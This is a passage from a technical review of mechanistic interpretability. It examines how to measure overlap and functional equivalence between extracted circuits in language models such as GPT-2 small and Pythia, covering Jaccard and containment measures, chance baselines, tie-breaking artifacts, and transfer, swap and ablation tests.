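The argument has a serious gap, because two circuits with nearly equal sums have similar outputs, but both outputs may differ from the full model's. Chen and colleagues cover this by assuming that the logits of any pruned circuit stay close to the model's. Taken literally, this assumption already makes every circuit faithful, so the counting is unnecessary. A related problem is that their formula uses the full model's logits as the baseline, so a circuit with no edges would match the model perfectly.

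The counting condition is also very hard to meet. In the 20-edge example, a second prompt would raise the number of possible values to 2,001², or about 4 million, while there are only 2^20, or about 1 million, circuits. The proof treats each head's or MLP's whole contribution as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. It also counts a logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Even if each logit could take only two values, a single prompt would give 2^50,257 combinations. The finer graph with 32,491 edges has at most 2^32,491 circuits, which is still far fewer.

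The condition is only slightly easier to meet when we track just the lead of one name over the other. For circuits with 1,000 of the 32,491 edges and an overlap of at most 5%, it can hold for fewer than 75 prompts, and again only with two possible values per prompt.

Real models may violate the other assumptions too:

- **Fixed effects.** An edge's effect depends on which other edges are present, as the AND and OR gates show. Attention multiplies signals together, and the proof leaves out the model's rescaling steps. A linear approximation around the full model is also least reliable for a circuit that removes 97% of the edges.
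- **A minimum lead.** GPT-2 small gets 0.7% of IOI sentences wrong, so on some others its lead is probably close to zero. It gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, which leaves plenty of room for other tokens.
- **What counts as an edge.** Since the proof's edges are whole components, its version of low overlap means that two circuits use mostly different heads and MLPs. The two IOI sheaves share 64.2% of their components, so they aren't an example of what the theorem describes.

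Even without these assumptions, a model with enough faithful circuits of a given size must have at least two with low overlap, because only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one. But the number of faithful circuits in a model has to be found by experiment. When the counting condition fails, this theorem doesn't explain alternative circuits, but they could still be common.

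### Can better tests restore a unique answer?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that whether an explanation is unique depends partly on the questions researchers ask about the model. It calls a behavior overdetermined if several mechanisms are each enough to produce it, and gives two parallel paths as an example.

In its example, the input X is 0 or 1, A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. To evaluate a circuit, the researcher sets everything outside it to 0, so forcing the value of a node outside the circuit doesn't change the circuit's output.

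| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the model perfectly on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between A and B, which no rule that treats the two alike can break. Once the test includes the forced values, only the circuit with both paths matches the model in every case. Adding tests can't increase this kind of ambiguity, because a circuit that has failed one test remains ruled out.

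Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 is a form of denoising, since it inserts A's value from the other input, which is why it reveals both paths of the OR gate. The unique answer includes every path that can affect the output, even though the model needs only one of them to get the right answer, so it is not a smallest sufficient circuit. A and B are still each sufficient, so the richer test doesn't refute the claim that the model has two sufficient circuits.

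The example is easy because the values to force are obvious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the right interventions is an open problem in larger networks, where redundant paths may work only in some contexts. Méloux and colleagues used the same kind of intervention on their XOR networks and still found several perfect matches.

Intervening on one component at a time can also miss redundancy. Suppose a component responds when at least three of five heads are active. Noising one head leaves four active, and denoising one head activates only one, so neither intervention changes whether the component responds. All five heads therefore appear unimportant, even though any three of them would form a sufficient circuit. A researcher would have to intervene on groups of heads to discover this.

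## Measuring how much two circuits overlap

Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap between their two IOI sheaves as close to what chance would produce. Checking this requires knowing how many edges two random circuits of the same sizes would share, and how many edges two ordinary runs of the method share. The 4.1% figure is a Jaccard index, and other measures give different figures for the same pair.

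### Three measures

The Jaccard index (also called intersection over union) divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number of edges in at least one of them. Its main weakness is that it doesn't separate differences in size from differences in content. The EAP-IG circuit for IOI that Zhang and colleagues tested has 6,498 edges, and their ACDC circuit has 402. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, the index would be only 0.06.

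Containment avoids this by looking in one direction at a time:

containment of A in B = edges in both circuits / edges in A

In the same example, the containment of the ACDC circuit in the EAP-IG circuit would be 100%, and the containment of the EAP-IG circuit in the ACDC circuit would be 6%. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which proposes a training method that concentrates a behavior in a smaller circuit, reports both measures for circuits found with different random seeds. For IOI, the median Jaccard index was 0.53, but the larger circuit typically contained 93% of the smaller one. These figures fit a larger circuit about 1.7 times the size of the smaller one.

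However, a large circuit can contain many of another circuit's edges just because of its size. The EAP-IG circuit has a fifth of GPT-2 small's edges, so it would contain about a fifth of a random circuit's edges, and the full model contains every circuit.

Both measures also give every edge the same weight, whether it carries most of the answer or does nothing. A weighted version replaces the counts with importance scores:

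weighted overlap = sum of the smaller scores / sum of the larger scores

Each sum runs over all the edges, and an edge scores zero in a circuit that lacks it. Suppose two circuits have 91 edges each and share only one. The shared edge scores 10 in both circuits, and every other edge scores 0.1. The Jaccard index is 0.006, but the weighted overlap is 0.36. The two IOI sheaves would probably also overlap more on a weighted measure, since they seem to share the three-edge chain that can do most of the task alone.

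Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), who introduced EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, suggest weighting the comparison by edge scores. They encourage researchers to publish these scores with their circuits, because others need them to calculate the measure. The result depends on the quality of the scores. EAP can give interchangeable edges a score of zero, and scores from different methods may be on different scales.

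Papers sometimes switch between overlap measures without noting the change. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a 78% overlap between two circuits in GPT-2 medium, or 25 of 32 heads. The 32 appear to be the heads in at least one of the circuits, which would make this a Jaccard index. An appendix reports a 22% overlap between one of these circuits and a Greater-Than circuit, but this is a containment: 4 of the 18 components in the Greater-Than circuit. The Jaccard index for that pair would be about 10%.

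### The overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two circuits with a and b edges are random selections from a model with N edges. Each edge in the first circuit has a probability of b/N of also being in the second, so on average they share

a × b / N

edges. For sheaves A and B this is 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491, or about 46, which gives a Jaccard index of 1.9%. The same calculation works for the first two sheaves in each of the series that Chen and colleagues list run by run.

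| Pair of IOI sheaves | Edges | Shared edges | Shared by chance | Jaccard index | Index by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| First two with the overlap penalty | 918 and 949 | 213 | 27 | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| First two without the penalty | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 | 18.5% | 1.5% |

A and B therefore have little in common, but they still share twice as many edges as random circuits would. The excess isn't due to chance. The number of edges shared by random pairs follows a hypergeometric distribution, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 here, and 96 or more would occur less than once in a billion draws. The search that produced A and B also penalized shared edges, so if all edges were interchangeable, the overlap should have been below the chance level.

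This baseline is easy to beat, though, because no extraction method picks at random from all 32,491 edges. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, their 330 circuits used only 464 different edges in total. Two random 50-edge circuits would share 0.08 edges on average if drawn from the full graph, but 5.4 if drawn from those 464 edges.

Whether A and B overlap more or less than chance depends on the pool of edges used for the baseline. The 20 penalized IOI sheaves use 7,382 edges in total. Two random selections from that pool, with the sizes of A and B, would share about 202 edges, more than twice as many as A and B do. This comparison is rough, since A and B don't belong to that series and may use edges outside the pool. But an overlap above one baseline and below the other makes sense for a search with a penalty, because the method draws on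 a limited set of useful edges and the penalty steers it away from those it has already used.

An overlap can also be statistically significant but small. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) applies the hypergeometric test to lists of the ten most important heads, and shows that the overlap expected by chance falls as the number of heads in the model grows. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, two random lists of ten share 0.7 heads on average and share three or more about 2% of the time. Three shared heads would therefore be statistically significant, even though the other seven on each list differ.

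Dividing the observed overlap by the chance level doesn't measure similarity well either, because the result depends heavily on circuit size. In *Circuit Condensation*, the Jaccard index of 0.53 for IOI is 205 times the chance level, while a higher index of 0.68 for an agreement task is only 59 times the chance level. If two 10-edge circuits in GPT-2 small share a single edge, their overlap is already 325 times what would be expected by chance.

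### The chance level for 20 circuits

Chen and colleagues' argument against a common core rests partly on how few edges, 11, all 20 penalized IOI sheaves share. An average sheaf in the series contains 2.86% of the model's edges, so the expected number common to 20 independent random circuits of that size is

32,491 × 0.0286^20 ≈ 4 × 10^−27

or effectively zero. Even three random circuits would share less than one edge on average, while the first three sheaves in the series share 105. Compared with chance, 11 edges is an enormous overlap.

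The sheaves also use only 7,382 different edges in total, about half of the roughly 14,300 that twenty random circuits of this size would use. The sheaves vary a lot, but they draw their edges from a restricted part of the model.

Chen and colleagues also divide the 11 common edges by the 7,382 edges in at least one sheaf, which gives 0.15%. This figure isn't comparable with a Jaccard index for two circuits. Each extra run can only shrink the set of common edges and enlarge the total, so the ratio tends to fall with more runs, even if every pair of circuits overlaps by the same amount.

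### Heads, edges and neurons

The 64.2% component overlap between sheaves A and B should also be compared with a baseline. Sheaf A involves 67.7% of the model's components and sheaf B involves 73.0%, so the lowest possible Jaccard index is 41%, reached when B includes every component that A lacks. Random sets of these sizes would have an index of about 54%, only modestly below the observed figure.

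In the Python documentation task, a more extreme case, the two sheaves share 93.0% of their components and 11.0% of their edges. Each contains nearly 90% of the model's components, so chance would give a component overlap of about 79%. The number of shared heads is therefore a weak measure of similarity between circuits that include most of the model's heads.

Measuring overlap between neurons instead of whole components can change the result again. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in several models. In the Gemma-2 models, EAP-IG circuits of whole components had a Jaccard index of 0.62 to 1.00 for every pair of tasks, and the circuits for IOI and a Boolean logic task were identical. For circuits of neurons, the index was at most 0.19 in every model, except for one pair of closely related tasks.

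The gap between edge and node overlap is sometimes narrower. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), resampling the examples for two behaviors in Gemma-2-2B gave Jaccard indices of 0.77 for edges and 0.86 for nodes on one behavior, and 0.58 and 0.62 on the other.

The right unit to compare depends on the claim. It is heads for a claim that two circuits use the same name-mover heads, and edges for a claim that information takes a different route through the model.

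### When ties decide the result

Many comparisons use only the top few items in a ranking. If several items tie at the cut-off, an arbitrary rule decides which ones are included. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) found that such a tie-breaking rule could account for almost all of an apparent overlap.

They trained transformers on synthetic tasks in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each prompt contains some hypotheses and a goal, and the model predicts the next command in the proof. For example, if the prompt provides proofs of p and q, and the goal is "p and q", the right command combines the two proofs. Four of the tasks need a single rule, and five need a combination of rules. The names and irrelevant hypotheses vary at random, but the rules stay the same.

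The main model has 8 layers with 128 heads each. Sheng and Fu compared a dense version with a sparse one, in which training forced 75% of the weights to be zero. They worked with three kinds of extracted graph:

- The core circuit contains attention outputs and MLP neurons that can preserve the right prediction when the other candidates are ablated.
- The extended support graph uses the same criterion but also includes components that read, route and write information.
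- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest graph tested, going down a learned ranking of components, that keeps the loss within a set budget.

To compare heads, they counted how many of a graph's connections pass through each head and took the ten heads with the highest counts. On prompts that both models solved, the average Jaccard index was 0.666, which means about eight of the ten heads were shared. On near misses, it was 0.554.

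However, many heads had the same count, and the software broke ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, using the same graphs and scores, the index fell to 0.028 for solved prompts and 0.027 for near misses, equivalent to about half a shared head out of ten.

Suppose, for example, that 100 heads in each model tie for ten places. If the software always takes the lowest-numbered heads, both lists contain the same ten and the index is 1. If it picks at random, the lists share one head on average and the index is about 0.05.

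Sheng and Fu tested the significance of the 0.666 by comparing it with random selections from the 31 heads that appeared in at least one of the top-ten lists. The random selections had an average overlap of 0.199, and the p-value was below 0.001. The test correctly ruled out chance, but it didn't reveal that the overlap came from the order of a list.

A low overlap between these models isn't surprising, because Sheng and Fu trained them separately, and heads with the same number in separately trained models needn't correspond. In another dense and sparse pair, they ranked the heads by the measured effect of ablating them. The average index over nine tasks was 0.0058, which is what a single shared head in a single task would give. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to measure overlap, not about whether one model has several circuits. But ties can cause the same problem within a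 model, especially when scores take few values, such as counts or masks rounded to 0 or 1.

### How the baseline affects the other comparisons

Sheng and Fu also compared connections, after grouping them by layer, by type of component and by their role in the circuits for single-rule tasks. On solved prompts, the top ten groups in the two models had a Jaccard index of 0.163. Groups picked at random averaged 0.126, which made the observed overlap look significant (p = 0.04). When they made high-scoring groups more likely to be picked, as they are in a real ranking, the random average rose to 0.155 and the overlap was no longer significant (p = 0.32).

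Repeated extraction from the same model gave an index of 0.78 to 0.80 for these groups. In the dense model, random selection from each run's candidates gave about 0.6, so the runs agreed more than chance. In the sparse model, random selection gave 0.75 to 0.77, almost as high as the real runs, which suggests that its runs had barely more than ten candidates for the ten places.

Comparing the order of the groups was more informative. Sheng and Fu used rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. Repeated runs scored 0.86 to 0.88, while randomly shuffled rankings scored about 0.4.

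When Sheng and Fu extracted core circuits twice, the average share of components in the circuits differed by at most 1 percentage point between runs. The circuits' size was stable, but this doesn't show that the two runs selected the same components.

They also used a version of containment to study how models learn to combine rules. For each combined task, they measured the share of its core circuit that lay outside all the circuits for its single-rule parts. This share was 34% and 16% in the two training conditions where accuracy on combined tasks improved most, and at most 5% in the other four. Circuit size could explain part of the difference. The circuits in those four conditions contained 71% to 78% of all candidate components, compared with 51% and 67% in the first two. If the single-rule circuits were similarly large, few components would have been left outside them.

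The ablation results are better evidence that the extra components matter. In one sparse model, removing them reduced accuracy on every combined task, in the worst case from 97.5% to 29.5%, but accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

### High overlap without faithfulness

Overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for two circuits to perform equally well. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, and one of them is the only connection from the input. Deleting that edge leaves a circuit that has a Jaccard index of 0.99 with the original but can't do the task. Two parallel paths, however, can both do the task without sharing any edges.

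Hanna and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, a circuit can include most of a manual circuit's nodes without having high faithfulness. For indirect object identification (IOI), the smallest edge attribution patching (EAP) circuit that included at least 90% of the manual circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG circuits for subject-verb agreement with a circuit found by exact patching. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlapped more with the patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was far less faithful. They think its faithfulness was probably lower because EAP had missed the edge from the input to MLP 0. An overlap measure that weights edges by their scores could have revealed this omission, provided the scores came from exact patching and not from EAP.

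They also ran circuits on each other's tasks. For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Across pairs of tasks, the Jaccard index correlated with faithfulness on the other task at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. These correlations are high, but the extremes are easy to predict, because circuits with almost nothing in common usually fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits usually succeed.

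Intermediate values were much less informative. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming an item's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a Jaccard index of 0.58 for nodes. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.20 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of Greater-Than had a similar index, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's version.

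No symmetric measure can predict a result that depends on the direction of the comparison, so Hanna and colleagues also tried containment. Containment reflected that the category circuit was large and included much of the others, but it also made some unrelated circuits look too similar, such as those for categories and Greater-Than.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares circuits for two versions of the same task in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and reports a Jaccard index of 0.46. On the first version, that version's own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, and the other version's circuit had 39%. On the second version, the figures were 108% and 96%. The index alone couldn't have shown which circuit would transfer better to the other version.

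### A procedure for comparing two circuits

The following steps avoid most of these problems:

1. Choose the unit that fits the claim, such as heads, edges or neurons, and use it for both circuits. If each circuit contains most of the units in the model, choose a finer one.
2. Match the sizes. With a ranking method, this means keeping the same number of edges in both circuits, ideally at several different sizes. If the sizes can't be matched, give the containment in both directions along with the Jaccard index and its maximum possible value.
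3. Break ties at random, repeat this many times and average the results. If the overlap varies a lot between repeats, the scores don't determine the list.
4. Calculate the overlap expected by chance, first with all the units in the model as the pool and then with only those that the method tends to select. For a ranked list, the random selections should also favor high-scoring items.
5. Compare the result with the overlap between repeated extractions under identical settings.

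The last step can also show that a difference is small. Bayat Makou and colleagues grouped prompts by how common their tokens were, then compared circuits within and between groups. For attention components, the average Jaccard index was higher within groups than between them in all five Pythia models. The difference was statistically significant in every model but only 0.014 to 0.042, so token frequency had a slight effect on which attention components the method selected.

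## Testing whether different-looking circuits compute the same thing

Circuits for common and rare tokens contain slightly different edges, but this doesn't show whether they compute anything different, because different sets of edges can perform the same computation. Circuits with the same heads can also differ in the signals those heads pass to each other. Four kinds of test examine the computation more directly, and most compare two groups of inputs for one task, such as prompts with common words and prompts with rare ones.

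### Running each circuit on the other group's inputs

For a transfer test, the researcher extracts one circuit from each group and runs both circuits on both groups. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* measures how much worse the borrowed circuit does:

shortfall from A to B = faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

Some shortfall will arise by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers drew two random samples from B's 200 test prompts, measured B's own circuit on each, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the 95th percentile of the differences, typically about 6 percentage points. A transfer fails if its shortfall is above the larger of the two groups' noise floors.

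This floor is probably too low because it keeps the circuit fixed. A second circuit for B, extracted from other prompts, might also have scored a few points lower. Transfer between several circuits extracted from the same group would give a fairer floor.

High faithfulness on two tasks can also mislead, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of only 0.12 on addition. The researchers then extracted a circuit of the same size from an equal mixture of the two tasks, and its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. It is impossible to tell from those two scores alone that the circuit combines mechanisms that are useless for each other's task.

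### Swapping internal signals

A swap test, or interchange intervention, is activation patching between the two groups of prompts. The researcher replaces one internal signal on a prompt from group A with its value on a prompt from group B, then checks whether the output changes to the group B prompt's answer. If swaps between groups work as often as swaps within a group, later components use the signal in the same way for both groups.

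The result depends on where the researcher makes the swap. Near the last layer, the residual stream at the final position already contains the answer, so a swap there would work even if the model had found the two answers by different methods. An earlier swap is more informative, if the signal already carries the relevant information at that point.

It also helps to choose carefully where transplanted activations come from. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) studies tasks in which the model must move a certain number of steps around a circle of concepts. It transplants activations from one task's circuit into another task and measures how well they repair the model's performance. One control uses activations from a circuit that moves the wrong number of steps. This control is stricter than using random activations, because it supplies the right kind of signal with only the content wrong.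 Transplants could repair performance even when the two circuits had few neurons in common.

### Ablating only the parts that differ

The researcher divides circuits A and B into a shared part, a part that only A has and a part that only B has, then ablates each part in the full model and measures performance on A's inputs and on B's. If the circuits are separate mechanisms, ablating the A-only part should hurt performance on A's inputs much more than on B's, and ablating the B-only part should do the reverse. If neither ablation hurts performance much, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have a redundant route.

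*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies this test to pairs of different tasks, using circuits made of whole heads and MLPs. It covers six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating a circuit's unshared part usually harmed other tasks at least as much as its own, but ablating the part unique to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

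A shared part that matters for both tasks may be one that most tasks need. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Before concluding that two circuits share a mechanism, researchers should check that ablating the shared part harms performance on an unrelated task less than on the two tasks being compared.

### Agreement on individual prompts

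To find out whether two equally accurate circuits fail on the same prompts, it isn't enough to count how often they agree, because two accurate circuits agree on most prompts even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits each get 90 of 100 prompts right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81 prompts (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on one (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% of prompts by chance.

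| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 |
| Only A right | 9 | 2 |
| Only B right | 9 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Agreement | 82% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.78 |

A kappa of 1 means that the circuits fail on exactly the same prompts. A kappa near 0 doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, since two extractions of one mechanism can each miss a few minor edges and so fail on different prompts. It is therefore more useful to compare the kappa with the one between repeated extractions from a single group.

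Kappa also can't compare two circuits that make no errors. The two IOI sheaves that Chen and colleagues found both answer every prompt correctly, so chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides by zero. Telling them apart would require harder prompts or a prompt-by-prompt comparison of logit differences.

### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues used most of these tests to study whether Pythia models copy common and rare words by different mechanisms. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

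They sorted words into four bands according to how often they occur in Pythia's training text, with 703 words per band and the same mix of word lengths in each. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three separately generated sets of prompts for each of the five models and five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. They chose ACDC's threshold once per model, using the control condition, so differences between bands can't come from the threshold.

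The four larger models got at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every band, and all their circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Pythia-70M got 30% to 67% right, so its results are less reliable.

| Model | Jaccard index within bands | Jaccard index between bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by edges in all five conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
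| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically significant but small, about 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation of the overlap across repeated extractions. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits, but those circuits worked about equally well on each other's prompts.

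Circuits also transferred well between bands. In the four larger models, they averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own band and 86% to 95% on the others. But circuits from the two rarer bands did better on common words than circuits from the two more common bands did on rare words. The difference was about 5 to 9 percentage points in three of the larger models and 20 points in Pythia-1.4B (92.1% against 71.7%). Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing much of what the others used.

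The larger models' circuits share most of their computation across conditions, even though few edges appear in all five. The strict core in the table's fourth column understates this overlap because it excludes an edge if ACDC replaces it with an interchangeable one in just one condition. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, they closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits in all four larger models.

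Transfer efficiency measures whether the edges outside the core are specialized. Bayat Makou and colleagues added a condition's extra edges to the strict core and compared the gains in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In Pythia-1.4B, the extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others. The same number of random edges added only 1 point.

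The test probably added every edge outside the strict core, including those that several conditions share, although the paper describes the added edges as ones found in a single condition. In every model, the gain on the edges' own condition equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If the test did add all the edges outside the core, the 81% to 97% figures are evidence that whole circuits transfer well, but not much evidence about edges unique to one band.

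The extra edges helped their own condition slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this comes from using corrupted prompts for ablation, since the advantage disappears with zero ablation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialization remains possible.

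In the swap test, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output changed to that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better. But they made these comparisons at the layer where swaps worked best, which was the last layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and a late one in the others. The result therefore mostly shows that the models represent their answers the same way for common and rare words, not that they compute them the same way.

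Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 78% to 93% of individual prompts. With average accuracies of 88% to 96%, circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, may be close to zero. Circuits from different bands agreed 1 to 3 percentage points more often than circuits from the same band, so the errors show no sign of specialization either.

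One real difference was that the models reached their final answer later for rare words, 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't know why, but the delay appears in both the full models and the circuits.

### Could the tests have missed a second mechanism?

A null result means little if the method can't detect real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three of four layers impaired only copying, and ablating the MLPs in those layers impaired only the memorized answers.

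The tests detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, while circuits for different rules averaged 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of their sizes. Each circuit got 99.9% of its own prompts right but only 57.7% of the other rule's prompts. Guessing would give about 50%, because scoring compared only the two rules' answers. Transfer efficiency was slightly negative.

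This control shows that the tests can detect a large difference. It is less clear whether they could distinguish two ways of copying that both use attention heads. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the tests could miss a difference between two mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions.

The main result also held on a second task, subject-verb agreement with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. On the three bands with matching word lengths, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Circuits were at most 1.9 points more accurate on their own band, and only Pythia-410M's advantage was statistically significant. The edges that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five conditions did about as well as the full circuits. But circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models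 transfer was better from common words to rare ones. This fits the view that the uneven transfer in the copying task came from circuit size. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't repeat the swaps on this task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide differences between them. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, including edges that the extraction method rejected. Doing this with the strict core raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points (from about 12% to 97%) in Pythia-1.4B. Two circuits with the same components but different edges become identical under this test, so they would transfer perfectly regardless of what their edges do. The two IOI sheaves, which share most of their components, would look much more alike than they are.

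### When the structure of the prompt changes

Transfer fails much more often when researchers change the structure of the prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares 32 versions of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The versions differ in wording, the number of people or objects, or the kind of names. The researchers used EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges.

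| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The last task is a form of copying, and all nine pairs transferred in both directions. This agrees with the Pythia result, although the models and the extraction method were different.

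When transfer fails in only one direction, one version of the task may need only part of the mechanism that the other needs, or the extraction may have gone better for one version. GPT-2 small provides an example of the second explanation. The circuit extracted from passive IOI sentences had a faithfulness of 0.52 on those sentences, while the circuit extracted from active sentences that mention the repeated name first had 0.85 on the same passive sentences. If a circuit extracted from other sentences works better than the original, the original was probably extracted poorly.

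Failures in both directions are stronger evidence. These are the seven cases, with the shortfalls in percentage points.

| Versions | Model | Shortfalls | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with names / with "Person X" and "Person Y" | GPT-2 small | 27.0 and 12.7 | 4.0 |
| IOI with names / with "Person X" and "Person Y" | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.2 and 10.1 | 3.2 |
| IOI with names / with "Person X" and "Person Y" | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.8 and 26.9 | 5.8 |
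| IOI with three people / with an extra clause | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.4 and 24.2 | 4.7 |
| First / last of eight boxes | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.0 and 18.1 | 12.2 |
| Third / last of eight boxes | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.8 and 12.1 | 5.8 |
| Fourth / last of eight boxes | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.1 and 5.9 | 5.3 |

Some of these are doubtful. For the third box, the borrowed circuit scored 12.1 points below the original, but its faithfulness of 96% was closer to the full model's 100% than the original's 108%. The 5.9-point shortfall in the last row barely exceeds the noise floor. The evidence for different mechanisms is strongest for names and letters, where transfer failed in both directions in all three models, and for the first and last boxes in Llama. Even in these cases, the borrowed circuits kept 52% to 79% faithfulness, so the mechanisms seem to share some steps.

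The order of the names also matters in IOI. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head it reaches, it looks for the earlier signals the head needs to keep attending to a given token, then traces those signals back in the same way. Two circuits count as different if they use different edges or if the same edge carries a signal in a different direction (roughly, a different kind of information).

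In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on wording. GPT-2's name-mover head 9.9 received very different signals in the two groups. The signals seemed to mark the right name as the second item in a pair when it came second, but matched more general features of the sentence structure when it came first. These descriptions of the signals come from a language model and are only suggestive.

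Franco and colleagues interpret this as two ways of identifying the right name, but a single mechanism might also produce the difference. The position signal from the S-inhibition heads changes with the order of the names, so signals that point in opposite directions could be two values of the same variable. This would fit Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which reversing those heads' signals made the model favor the other name.

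Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuits transfer. The EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small transferred in only one direction. On sentences where the right name comes second, the circuit from the opposite order had a faithfulness of 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those sentences. The reverse swap lowered faithfulness only from 0.59 to 0.55. These results aren't enough to decide whether the model uses one mechanism or two.

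### When both names appear twice

In the standard account of IOI, the circuit discards the repeated name, which doesn't determine an answer when both names are repeated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on such sentences by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Another version mentioned Mary a third time.

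| Mentions of "Mary" | Logit difference of the model | Logit difference of the original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
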